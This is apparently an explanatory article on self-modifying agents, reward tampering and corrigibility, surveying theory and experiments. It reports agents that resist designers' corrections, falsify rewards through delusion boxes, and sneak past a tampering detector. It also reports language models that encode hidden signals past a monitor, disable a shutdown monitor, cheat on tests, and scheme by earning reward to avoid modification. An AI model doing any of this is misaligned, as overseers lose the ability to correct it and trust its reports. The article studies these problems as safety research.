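The agent can still edit itself, for example by switching to a program that behaves the same way but runs faster. Its utility function doesn't have to penalise self-modification, which helps because designers would find it hard to write a penalty that exempted only the useful edits. Bill Hibbard had earlier proved that at least one optimal policy doesn't modify itself, but that is true even of ignorant agents. Theorem 16 covers every optimal policy, however the agent chooses between equally good actions.

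The guarantee holds only for the sequence of actions that the agent itself chooses. A successor might contain terrible instructions for situations that its own actions would never lead to, and these could matter if a fault or an intruder acted in its place. The model also assumes that the environment doesn't react to the edit itself. This excludes Omohundro's cases of revenge and payment, in which others treat the agent differently because they know its goal has changed.

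Everitt, Filan and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by their original goal, since they defined these agents as maximising that goal. The theorem adds that the agents' successors do equally well. It does not show that a real AI system would be this kind of agent, and some philosophers deny that rationality requires it to be. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take the means to its ends, because it no longer has any reason to pursue that goal.

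An agent chooses whether to edit its goal while the old goal is still in force. If the chess agent uses that goal to rank its actions, including the edit, by their long-run results, it compares 1.5 with 6 and leaves its code alone. A realistic agent judges its edits by its present goal, but a hedonistic one does not. Whether an agent preserves its goal therefore depends on how it evaluates changes to itself, which intelligence alone does not settle. Everitt, Filan and colleagues similarly conclude that Omohundro's goal-preservation drive works only in an agent that foresees what its edits will do and judges them by its current utility function.

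### Edits with uncertain effects

Theorem 16 assumes that the agent already behaves optimally and knows what every edit would do. A self-improving system edits itself because its behaviour is not yet optimal, and it may have to guess what the edits will do.

Suppose the realistic chess agent has written new search code that should raise its average from 0.6 to 0.7 a step. If the code works, installing it is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.9. But the code also has a 5% chance of corrupting the agent's goal and leaving a successor that earns 0.1 a step. The expected value of installing it is then 0.95 × 6.9 + 0.05 × 1.5, or about 6.6. This is still more than the 6 the agent expects from keeping its current code, so it installs the new code. It would make the same choice at any risk below about 17%.

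Ten edits with a 5% risk each would leave only a 60% chance that the original goal survived. The agent may lose its goal this way even if it estimates every risk correctly, whereas Yampolskiy worried about mistakes that build up over many edits. A careful agent would test the code first if it could do so with few resources, and Omohundro expects self-improving systems to deliberate at length for this reason. A Gödel machine reduces the risk further by reasoning from an exact description of its own code and hardware, but it has to give up any improvement it cannot prove useful.

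### Protecting the wrong goal

A realistic agent applies the same test to its designers' corrections as to its own edits. Suppose the designers find that they specified the chess agent's goal wrongly, and the corrected agent would earn 0.3 a step by the old goal. The agent values being corrected at the next step at 0.6 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.3, and being left alone at 6. It would therefore give up as much as 2.7, the value of more than four steps of honest play, to prevent the correction. Omohundro's chess robot would even resist learning to play checkers, because it would then play less chess.

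A current-goal agent would not consider the goal its designers regret a flaw. This is a reason to doubt that a sufficiently intelligent AI would notice such a mistake and correct it itself, as some people hope. According to *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, AIs that can improve themselves probably will, but they won't necessarily want the changes people would like.

Judging by its present goal also causes trouble when an agent is supposed to change as it learns. Some designers would let an agent's utility function change as it finds out what people want. Everitt, Filan and colleagues warn that a realistic agent of this kind will want to modify itself to stop learning, because its future utility function would lead it away from its current goal. Designers also often make an agent occasionally try actions that seem inferior, in case its beliefs about the world are wrong.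 The agent expects these actions to lower its utility, so it may modify itself to stop trying them.

People have some leverage as long as they can switch the agent off. If the agent would be shut down after its next move, refusing correction is worth only 0.6 and accepting the new goal is worth 3.3, so it does better to accept. Omohundro likewise expects a system to accept a change of goal if it is convinced that the alternative, such as being shut down, is worse. The leverage disappears once the agent can prevent both shutdown and correction, so some researchers have looked for designs that accept correction without a threat.

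### The delusion box

An agent can keep its goal and still falsify the information it uses to judge success. Omohundro's chess robot has a register in its memory that counts the games it has won. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, adding to the register directly works better than playing chess. Omohundro's solution is to define the goal by what should happen in the world, so that raising the number does not by itself achieve the goal.

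Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), study the problem with an imaginary device, the delusion box, through which the agent receives all its observations. At each step, the agent sends an instruction to the world and a program to the box, which uses the program to turn the real observation into the one the agent receives. At first, the box passes everything on unchanged. Ring and Orseau consider four agents that differ mainly in their utility functions. All four are based on AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that takes into account every computable environment consistent with its experience.

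- The reinforcement learning agent maximises reward, and programs the box to show it a reward of 1 at every step. It doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. If honest work earns an average reward of r, the agent will use the box by the time it puts the probability that there is one above 1/(2 − r). With the chess agent's 0.6, that is about 71%.
- The goal-seeking agent earns a single point when its observations match its goal, and prefers to earn it soon. It uses the box whenever the box can display those observations in fewer steps than real work would take.
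- The prediction-seeking agent earns a point each time it correctly predicts what it will observe next. It programs the box to produce a simple pattern.
- The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can. The box hides the part of the world it still has to learn about, so it does not use the box consistently.

All four agents keep their original utility functions, and three of them get more utility by using the box. Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine would not prevent this. If the machine's utility is its total future reward, a proof that falsifying its observations brings more reward also proves that doing so is useful. Schmidhuber mentions a similar task in which the highest reward comes from repeating one "pleasure center-activating" action for ever. The machine might then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher,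 and keep repeating that action.

The chess agent has the same weakness, because its original goal is to maximise the reward it receives. Everitt, Filan and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 16 does not stop it from altering the chessboard program to give high reward when the agent hasn't won. Judging by its original goal, the realistic agent values rewriting that goal at 1.5, honest play at 6 and a constant reward of 1 at 10. It therefore refuses to rewrite its goal but would choose false rewards over honest play.

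An agent that uses the box may still be dangerous. The reinforcement learning agent can falsify its reward without altering its other observations, so it can still see its surroundings. When Ring and Orseau also let the environment change the agents' code, this agent could lose its falsified reward. They argue that, in a simplified case, it behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its own code intact. The goal-seeking agent has a harder choice because it must blind itself to use the box. It might first make itself safe by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

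Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the most suitable design for an AGI, though they argue for this mostly informally. Such an agent would have no particular interest in human welfare and might learn a great deal from experiments that people would want to stop. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, responds that other agents can also avoid the delusion box if their utility functions refer to an accurate model of the world.

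### Would such an agent improve itself?

Omohundro concludes that a current-goal agent will improve itself, because a better chess algorithm takes resources to develop only once but benefits the agent for the rest of its life. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, also starts from an agent's concern for its present goals but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that if people have reason to fear an AI more capable than they are, an AI has reason to fear a more capable successor.

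Salib imagines an AI that makes paper clips and builds a better one. If it gives its successor a copy of its objective, and each AI gets credit only for the clips it makes itself, the two will compete for metal. Even if they shared a single objective that counts all clips, training might give them different goals. The first AI may have learned to value bending metal, since that was how it earned reward. The second may discover that casting clips is more efficient and learn to value casting. The second AI would make more clips, but the first would judge the result a failure.

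Salib cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a world with too few keys. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest. An AI that changed its own code or continued its own training would run a similar risk. Salib adds that the changed version would not want to change back.

On this view, the outcome depends on when AI systems acquire three abilities: recognising the danger, improving AI, and giving a more capable system the goals they intend. Salib expects them to come in that order, because most people can understand the danger, few can advance AI research, and nobody has worked out how to give an AI the intended goals. An AI of roughly human ability would therefore prefer to wait, and progress would level off for a time, "at least if the AIs have any say".

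The main objection to Salib's argument is that many improvements would not change the AI's goal. An AI could run on faster hardware, make more copies of itself or speed up a subroutine in a way it could prove harmless. Salib answers that building better hardware would give people time to notice, that a mind running much faster might develop different priorities, and that copies would compete if each valued only its own output. These answers work less well against a simple software speedup, or for an AI whose goal concerns the state of the world and is the same for every copy. Salib's argument is strongest for neural networks, whose goals are spread across billions of parameters that the AI cannot interpret, and weak for an AI that can read its goal and copy it exactly.

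Even an AI that could not rule out a change of goal might accept the risk, as the chess agent did with its new search code. If it held back, AIs that cared less about keeping their goals could also overtake it. Salib thinks cautious AIs might coordinate to prevent this, perhaps by showing one another their code. They might also try to stop people from building more capable systems by corrupting research data, adding bugs or damaging hardware.

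In 2024, Salib observed that GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models, could easily explain the danger but did not seem very good at machine learning research. Since then, AI models have taken on much of that research at Anthropic, and progress there has accelerated even though nobody has solved how to give AI systems the right goals. So far, the evidence is against Salib's forecast of a plateau. The argument about incentives has not been tested as clearly, because people still decide to train each new model, and the models doing the research may not have goals of their own that a successor could threaten.

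## Designs meant to remove the incentive

If designers cannot keep an agent away from its reward function, they can try to change what the agent maximises so that it gains nothing by tampering. Everitt and colleagues describe several such designs and work out how each would behave in the world of rocks and diamonds. A design that succeeds should keep working as the agent becomes more capable, because the agent would have no reason to use its greater skill at tampering.

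### Scoring plans by the present reward function

When a standard agent chooses an action at step k, it maximises the sum, over all later steps t, of

R(Sₜ, Θₜ)

It can therefore gain by changing the later settings, Θₜ. The alternative, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, is to maximise the sum of

R(Sₜ, Θₖ)

Only one subscript is different. The agent predicts the states a plan would lead to and scores them all with its current settings, Θₖ. It cannot improve that score by changing the settings, because Θₖ was fixed when it began to choose.

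At the start of the gridworld, the settings are +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. Suppose the agent considers flipping the diamond setting and then pushing one rock and one diamond into the goal area. A standard agent expects 2 points a step from this plan. Under the current settings, the plan is worth 1 − 1 = 0, while pushing in only the rock is worth 1.

The agent's goal can still change, because the user may correct it. The agent might push rocks into the goal area for a while, meet the user, and then push them all out again to make room for diamonds. Its response to a possible correction depends on whether it plans for the change, like the realistic agent in the previous section, or plans as if its current goal would guide all its later choices, like the ignorant agent.

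The realistic version predicts that a corrected agent would remove the rocks, which is a loss under its current settings. It therefore walks around the user, leaves both settings alone and gathers rocks. Everitt and colleagues would still call this tampering, because the designers assumed that the agent would not avoid the user.

The ignorant version has no reason to avoid correction. The user's square is directly in its path, so it crosses the square, receives the right settings and uses them to score its next plans. It then gathers diamonds, as the designers intended. This result depends on the layout of the grid, because the agent is indifferent to correction and would not go out of its way to get it. If the user stood in a far corner, the same agent would go straight for the rocks.

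Everitt and colleagues recommend the realistic agent when protecting the reward function from accidents matters most, and the ignorant agent when users need to be able to change it. Designers may get either one without choosing it. SARSA, a learning algorithm that updates its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next, may tend to produce realistic agents. Q-learning, which updates its estimates as if the agent will take the best available action next, may tend to produce ignorant ones.

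### Three assumptions about the reward function

The analysis of the realistic agent assumes that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. The assumption fails if others can read the code and respond to it, as in Omohundro's examples of revenge and payment. It hardly holds for an AI system in a laboratory, since engineers may inspect the system's code before deciding whether to deploy it.

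The reward function must also carry no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise the agent might alter it to learn something useful from the user's reaction. The ignorant agent does not need this assumption, because it plans as if it would never observe the altered function.

Finally, the reward for a step must depend on the state of the world at that step, not on which reward function is in force. Suppose the designers add a bonus of one point for every step at which the diamond setting is +1, to encourage correction. The bonus is part of the present reward function, so even an agent that scores plans by that function has a reason to flip the setting itself.

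Everitt and colleagues accept that real systems will often violate these assumptions to some degree, and want designers to judge the consequences case by case.

### Learning what the user intends

An agent could instead maximise the sum of R(Sₜ, Θ*), where Θ* is the settings the user intends. The agent cannot see or change Θ*, and it treats what the user says and does as evidence about Θ*. Everitt and colleagues call this direct learning.

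Suppose the agent in the gridworld thinks it equally likely that the user wants diamonds and no rocks, or rocks and no diamonds. Pushing in a diamond is worth +1 a step in one case and −1 in the other, so it is worth 0 on average. If the user's answer is right nine times out of ten, acting on it is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 a step on average. The agent therefore visits the user as soon as it can, then gathers whatever the user seems to want. It ignores any source it knows to be unreliable.

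Three similar assumptions apply to the user's messages and other data. If they hold, the agent's only possible reason to interfere with the data is to make it more informative about Θ*. Even that can go badly wrong, as in Everitt and colleagues' example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user.

The weakest part of the design is the agent's rule for interpreting evidence. The agent never observes Θ* or the true reward, so it cannot learn from experience how closely the user's messages match them. The designers have to specify that relationship. In the example above, a genuine message saying "diamonds" should raise the agent's confidence in diamonds from 50% to 90%, while a message produced by a faulty transmitter, or by the agent's own tinkering, should leave it at 50%. If the designers' rule treats every message as genuine, the agent will be 90% confident in either case. If the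 rule treats genuine messages as faulty, the agent will ignore real corrections.

In a related result, the off-switch game, a robot that is unsure what a person wants lets that person switch it off. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, makes a more basic objection to this result: it depends on the robot already trying to do what the person wants, and building such a robot is an open problem.

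Another design removes the need to specify how evidence relates to the user's wishes. The designers choose a fixed, safe policy, and the agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ, Θ̃ₜ), where Θ̃ₜ stands for the settings that would have been in force at step t if the agent had followed that policy. In the gridworld, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user responds can work out that the settings would then favour diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. The agent gains nothing by avoiding the user or flipping a setting, because neither changes what would have happened under the safe policy.

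This works only if the user responds to the same events in the same way in the real and imagined worlds. Even then, the agent may ignore a correction that the safe policy would never have prompted. Suppose the user sees the agent scratching the floor as it pushes rocks, and changes the reward function to forbid scratching. If the agent had followed the safe policy and stayed beside the user, it would have scratched nothing and received no correction, so it ignores the change and keeps scratching.

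Both designs can require a great deal of computation, but unlike the ignorant agent, they can prepare for several goals the user might turn out to have. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches in an agent that learns what the user intends but is indifferent to changes in the learning process. If the learning went wrong, the user could replace it with a process that always returned the current reward function, and the agent would have no reason to resist.

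### Rewarding beliefs instead of observations

An agent with no incentive to alter its reward function may still feed that function false information, as Ring and Orseau's agents do with the delusion box. Everitt and colleagues adapt the gridworld to show this. The agent sees only four squares at a time, and the reward function counts the diamonds the agent sees in the goal area. The agent can stick pictures of diamonds on its camera lens. It gets the highest reward by covering all four squares in its view with pictures and walking to the goal area.

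A reward function with access to everything the agent has done and seen can in principle solve the problem. In this grid, it could reward the agent only for moving one step up and one step right and then stopping, which pushes the diamond into place. But designers who knew the right moves in such detail could simply program the agent to make them.

Hibbard's more practical proposal is to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world, R(Bₜ, Θ). An agent that sticks a picture on its lens knows it has done so, so its belief about where the real diamonds are stays the same, and so does its reward. The agent still needs observations to keep its beliefs accurate. In the gridworld, it sees clearly at first and can later remove the pictures, so it has reason to track the real diamonds to predict what it will see. A suitable reward function can therefore get it to move the real diamonds.

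The reward function must read the agent's beliefs, which is difficult if their format can change. One version of the agent's world model might record 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained version might record it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the old format would then reward the opposite of what it rewarded before. This is a particular problem for a self-improving agent, because its world model is one of the first things it would want to improve. If the agent takes such changes into account when planning, it may refuse to update the model, or it may rewrite the reward function to match. An agent that ignores them has neither incentive, but someone still has to keep the reward function compatible with the model. The agent's observations must also sometimes reveal whether it has completed the task, because its beliefs cannot contain information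 that it never received.

*Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) describes an agent whose beliefs include a model of people, and these simulated people rate how good each outcome is. If the agent uses people's values at each moment, it can raise its score by making people easier to please. If it keeps using their values from an earlier date, it has a reason to remove the part of its own program that is supposed to update them.

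Hibbard's design uses current values but gives a score of zero to any action that raises people's ratings by changing the people themselves. To find such actions, the agent compares people's ratings of the same series of events before and after the action. The strictest version of the test allows no increase at any later time. It would also score teaching people to enjoy music as zero if they then rated the same concerts more highly. The penalty applies to past actions, and the agent must learn from it which future actions to avoid. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that the agent would learn this correctly, and suggests estimating the probability that it would.

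### Separating the feedback from the action

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes and tests a design that works with ordinary neural networks. A supervisor tells the agent how good an action would be, including its long-term effects, so the agent maximises only the next approval score. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the supervisor's answer.

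Suppose the supervisor gives working a score of 1 and tampering a score of 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives next. An agent that gets feedback on the action it has just taken receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, let p be the probability that the action the agent actually carries out is tampering. The average feedback is then

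- 1 + 10p when the question is about working
- 0 + 10p when the question is about tampering

Working is ahead of tampering by 1 for any value of p. The agent may still tamper occasionally, but the extra points no longer give it an incentive to do so.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the supervisor's feedback on every action. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real situations. An action might raise only the feedback on itself, for example by persuading the supervisor that it is a good idea. The settings in the gridworld would also break the assumption if they applied to approval, because they reverse scores instead of adding to them. If they reversed the supervisor's feedback more than half the time, the agent would learn the opposite of what the supervisor wanted.

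The tests took place in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built as a "unit test" for tampering incentives. The distance between two blocks on the floor represents the feedback, and the agent can push or throw the blocks. Moving one block falsifies the feedback for a single step, and moving the other falsifies it from then on.

In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 point each and then opens a door to reach a large apple worth 10. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent read ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

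| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard RL with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard RL with a reward the agent cannot touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is probably the rate of accidental collisions. Decoupled approval matched that rate. The table's two approval results come from a policy gradient algorithm, which adjusts the policy directly. With Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

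Much of the improvement came from maximising only the next approval score. Without decoupling, the agent worked on its task until it came across a block, and then threw it. It did not look for blocks, because future opportunities to tamper did not affect the score it was maximising. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering.

The penalty for detected tampering failed, although the detector had earlier caught every episode that involved tampering by a standard agent it had not seen in training. An agent trained against the detector learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes.

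The supervisor in these tests was unrealistically good. It was a neural network taken from the agent trained with a secure reward, so it already knew how to do the task. Training also took about 100 million steps, far more than a person could supervise.

### Versions for language models

In *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tried a similar idea on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google DeepMind language model. Training reinforces each step only for the reward and approval it earns at that step. The approval comes from an overseer who judges how useful the step will be later, and this judgement must not depend on what actually happens afterwards. Unlike decoupled approval, MONA gives feedback on the action the agent actually takes.

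One experiment put Gemini in a position like that of an AI engineer that helps write its own tests. Gemini wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote a program that had to pass them. A separate model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they were thorough. With ordinary RL, Gemini learned to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass. Its reward rose, but its programs did badly on high-quality tests it had not seen. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better programs, because easy tests brought no extra reward at the step when it wrote them.

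In another experiment, the model summarised loan applications and then approved or rejected them using only those summaries. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary RL taught the model to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality.

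The hidden signal returned when the researchers made approval depend on results. They had a frozen copy of the model decide on each loan and scored the summary by the outcome. The model being trained learned to influence the frozen one through the tone of its summaries. An overseer who rates an AI's research by running it and seeing what scores well could create the same problem.

MONA does not stop tampering that takes a single step, and it leaves the agent with an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step. It also discourages good plans that the overseer cannot understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, which baffled top players until they saw that it was brilliant. The researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, and presented it as preparation for much more capable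 ones.

A good overseer may be hard to produce. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) revisits a third MONA experiment, a gridworld in which an agent should push one box into a hole but can block a camera and score twice. In the original results, a standard agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes, while a MONA agent with a perfect overseer never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for about 1,500 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it may have learned too little either to cheat or to do the task. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a learned overseer would stop a competent agent from cheating.

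Hudson's design starts from an agent that would resist correction and changes its objective in three stages.

1. Let the agent refuse any correction at no cost, so that it has no reason to spend effort on preventing one.
2. Reward each action according to how well it would serve the original goal if the agent refused all corrections, whether or not it really does.
3. Add a small bonus for accepting corrections, and have the agent care only about the next reward.

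In the world of rocks and diamonds, an agent whose original goal is rocks would take the direct route, because it could refuse the correction and so would gain nothing from a detour around the user. The bonus would then make it accept the correction, and it would gather diamonds from then on.

In this design, the agent receives each reward after choosing an action but before the action takes effect, so editing the reward function comes too late to increase that reward. Hudson proves that this timing removes the incentive to tamper even for an agent that has mistakenly learned to value the reward itself, provided that it still cares only about the next reward. The design does not discourage the agent from blocking corrections when doing so leaves its reward unchanged, so designers must ensure that interfering with the correction channel lowers the reward at least slightly.

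Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by describing the goal in a prompt. The models had to write code for tasks where they could pass the tests only by exploiting them. A monitor would shut a model down if it detected an intention to cheat, but the model could disable the monitor. When their goal was simply to pass the tests, the models disabled it 73% of the time. With the transformed goal, they did so 1% of the time. They still cheated on about 92% of tasks, because the original goal of passing the tests had not changed. The experiment shows that these models can follow such a goal when a prompt describes it, but not that training would give them one.

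Separating feedback from reward can also help when a model grades its own work. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, found that small language models inflated their grades less when the grades did not determine their reward. They warn that a model that understands its situation might still inflate its grades for other reasons, such as to influence whether people deploy it.

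### What the designs leave open

None of these designs supplies a correct reward function. An agent that scores plans by its present reward function will keep gathering rocks if that function favours rocks and nobody corrects it. Direct learning needs a correct account of how people's behaviour reveals what they want, and approval-based designs need a supervisor who can tell good actions from bad ones. Everitt and colleagues say they leave this problem open.

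The designs also describe what an agent maximises, but developers do not write an objective into a neural network. They choose a training signal, and training adjusts the network until its behaviour scores well. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes only the incentive RL provides for cheating over several steps, and that a model could still cheat for reasons of its own. Hudson thinks it reasonable to expect a network to care only about the next reward unless trained otherwise, but does not claim to know what happens inside one. A network trained on decoupled approval could behave perfectly throughout training and still pursue another goal when it had the chance.

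## Whether training on reward produces an agent that wants reward

The agents in the theorems maximise reward because theorists defined them that way, but a trained neural network may aim at something else. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that such a network will usually not aim at reward. If this is right, premise 3 of the argument for tampering is false of many trained systems, including some that could easily edit their reward function.

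Turner counts an agent as a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. A cleaning robot would qualify if it would rather collect the reward and leave the floor dirty than clean the floor and get no reward.

### What a training update strengthens

The argument concerns policy-gradient methods, which developers often use to train language models. The policy gives each possible action a probability. Once the network has tried an action, the algorithm changes its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour:

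change in parameters = learning rate × reward × (direction that makes the action just taken more likely)

Many versions subtract an average reward first, so that actions with below-average results become less likely. Either way, the reward only sets the size and sign of the change. Nothing in the formula requires the network to predict the reward, value it or have any concept of it.

An action the network never tries does not enter the formula. Suppose tampering would yield ten times the reward of honest work, but the policy tries it only once in a million episodes. A training run of 100,000 episodes then has about a 90% chance of containing no tampering. If it contains none, the updates are the same as if tampering yielded no reward. Some learning algorithms provably reach the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs assume that the agent keeps trying every action. Turner points out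 that an agent that did this in the real world would soon destroy itself.

Even successful tampering reinforces itself only if it changes the reward used in the training update. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) gives the example of an AI that raises the rewards recorded in a log file. If the training program takes its rewards from somewhere else, the edit doesn't strengthen the AI's tendency to tamper.

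Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may later work out that the button causes these updates. Pressing it would make the robot more inclined to press it again, but a robot that plans only around rubbish has no reason to want that. It may even avoid the button, for the same reason that a current-goal agent refuses to rewrite its goal.

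The outcome could differ if the robot bumped into the button early in training, before it had settled aims or understood what the button did. The update would then make pressing more likely. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the system can foresee the effects of pressing it. On this view, restricting access is especially valuable early in training, whereas for a reward maximiser it becomes more important as the system's abilities grow.

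Selecting for high reward may not produce an agent that pursues reward, although many people find it obvious that it will. Turner answers that evolution selected for leaving descendants, yet people mostly want other things. Selection for reward also favours pursuing anything that reliably accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward by reaching the exit of a maze, and the exit is the only red object, training equally favours seeking reward, seeking exits and seeking red things.

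Turner sees the same mistake in the argument by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne that advanced agents will intervene in how their reward is provided. But Cohen and his coauthors assume an agent that forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from and plans accordingly. Developers could build such an agent by having a system search, at every step, for the plan with the highest predicted reward. Turner accepts that AIXI, which works this way, would tamper, but doubts that trained networks will resemble it. So they disagree partly about how future systems will choose their actions.

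### How reward could still become the goal

A system that can plan may foresee the gain from tampering without having tried it. In 2022, Turner argued that a network would learn what reward was only after it had acquired other goals, so reward was unlikely to become its main goal. Turner withdrew this argument in 2025 because language models are trained on text about reward and reward hacking before any training on reward begins. Early in reward training, a model given a coding task may already reason that the tests check only three inputs, so it needs to handle only those. If its answer passes, the training update strengthens that reasoning along with the answer.

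The model must also care about the gain it foresees. In an example from the debate over Turner's essay, an agent that values raspberries knows that a maze contains a blueberry that gives 100 times as much reward as a raspberry. Turner expects a sufficiently reflective agent to stay out of the maze, because the blueberry would train it to stop caring about raspberries. Critics reply that an agent able to predict this change could also predict the reward, and would enter the maze to get it.

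The agent might also eat the blueberry to keep its taste for raspberries, but whether this works depends on the learning algorithm. If training compares whole policies at the end of each episode and strengthens those that scored well, a raspberry lover that scores badly will lose out to other policies, so it has reason to eat the blueberry. If training instead reinforces particular desires as the agent acts on them, it is safer for the agent to avoid the blueberry and the reward that comes with it.

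Training can also favor reward seeking when the AI never discovers how to tamper with its reward, for example by overwriting a file. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a coding AI whose reward depends partly on how many tests its programs pass. If 2% of the tests are wrong, an AI that cares only about correct code can pass at most 98% of them, while one that cares about reward can pass them all. The reward seeker's advantage is small, but it applies repeatedly during training.

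Training on many different tasks could add to this advantage. *Physics of RL* (2026) presents a simple mathematical model in which an AI sometimes reasons about reward and sometimes does not. On each task,

expected reward = p × (average reward when it reasons about reward) + (1 − p) × (average reward when it does not)

The probability p that the AI reasons about reward starts out very small. Training increases p if such reasoning brings better results, but it also improves the AI's skill at the task itself, which may catch up before p has grown much. If reasoning about reward carries over between tasks and task-specific skills do not, each extra task helps increase p on every task but does little to improve skill at the others. Above a certain number of tasks, the model's "critical diversity", the AI learns to seek reward. This number is higher when p starts out smaller.

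Turner had allowed for this possibility in 2022, when he noted that training on tasks as varied as mazes and sonnets might reinforce thoughts about reward in many different contexts. The model makes the idea precise, but it assumes that reasoning about reward helps and transfers well, and researchers would have to measure whether it does in real training. Other general skills, such as arithmetic, also transfer. Mallen and Shlegeris add that developers may use only a few kinds of reward function, in which case an AI could do just as well with a separate habit for each.

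An AI might also reach tampering through a series of smaller hacks. Suppose a coding model has a one-in-a-million chance per episode of overwriting its scorer, the program that marks its work, but a one-in-1,000 chance of writing code that recognises a particular test and returns the expected answer. Reinforcing this trick may make similar ones more likely, because a network's actions share parameters. If the trick becomes routine, and one in 1,000 of the model's attempts then goes on to overwrite the scorer, training could reach the overwrite within a few thousand episodes. The process can also stop early. Mallen and Shlegeris describe an AI that is penalised for a hack a few times, stops trying it, and so never finds a subtler version that would have earned more reward.

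Between 2022 and 2025, Turner came to consider reward optimisation more likely, partly because AIs might imitate stories about AIs that crave reward. Turner still predicted that ordinary training would not by itself produce a clear case, meaning a system that, in varied situations, chose reward over the task more than 70% of the time and interfered with the reward signal itself.

### Motives that fit the same training record

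Neither good behaviour in training nor a record of hacks shows what a system wants. Mallen and Shlegeris treat a motive as any pattern in a network that favours actions predicted to lead to a particular result. They then ask how much influence over the finished system the pattern would gain through those actions. In their simplified account of training, three kinds of motive gain as much influence as possible.

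- A fitness seeker wants training to select it, or wants something that leads directly to selection. A reward seeker is the standard example. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes another kind, which wants to be in use after training and would give up reward to get there.
- A schemer wants something that it can achieve only later, such as long-term power. It earns reward so that training and the developers leave it in place.
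- A kludge is a collection of narrower motives, such as passing tests in one setting and flattering users in another, which together earn the maximum reward.

The list leaves out a system that wants only what its developers intended, because a flawed reward function puts such a system at a disadvantage. Training could still produce one, since it stops well short of the highest possible reward and its result depends partly on the network's starting point. Pressure towards simplicity favours a single aim that applies everywhere, while pressure towards speed favours ready-made habits. Many more long-term goals would make an AI scheme than there are forms of reward seeking, which is a reason to expect schemers. But a schemer has to keep reasoning about why it wants reward, and if that reasoning never changes its behaviour in training, it may fade until only the desire for reward remains.

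Mallen's follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), warns that this approach leaves out what happens when AIs reflect on their goals or pass ideas to one another, and that reflection might be the main influence on their motives. The omission matters most for a self-improving system, which could decide how its next round of training should work.

### Models that reason about their scorer

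Researchers have begun to look for reward seeking in large language models. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studies models that reason about how someone might be scoring or supervising them, even when the task gives them no reason to. According to OpenAI, such reasoning became more common during part of the training of its model o3, in games as well as in tests of ability and alignment. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a sceptical commentary on the transcripts, points out that successful reward hacking remained very rare over the same period.

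A model's written reasoning is also hard to interpret. If the model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it may want reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. As Turner noted in 2025, it may also be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or imitating what it has read about AIs.

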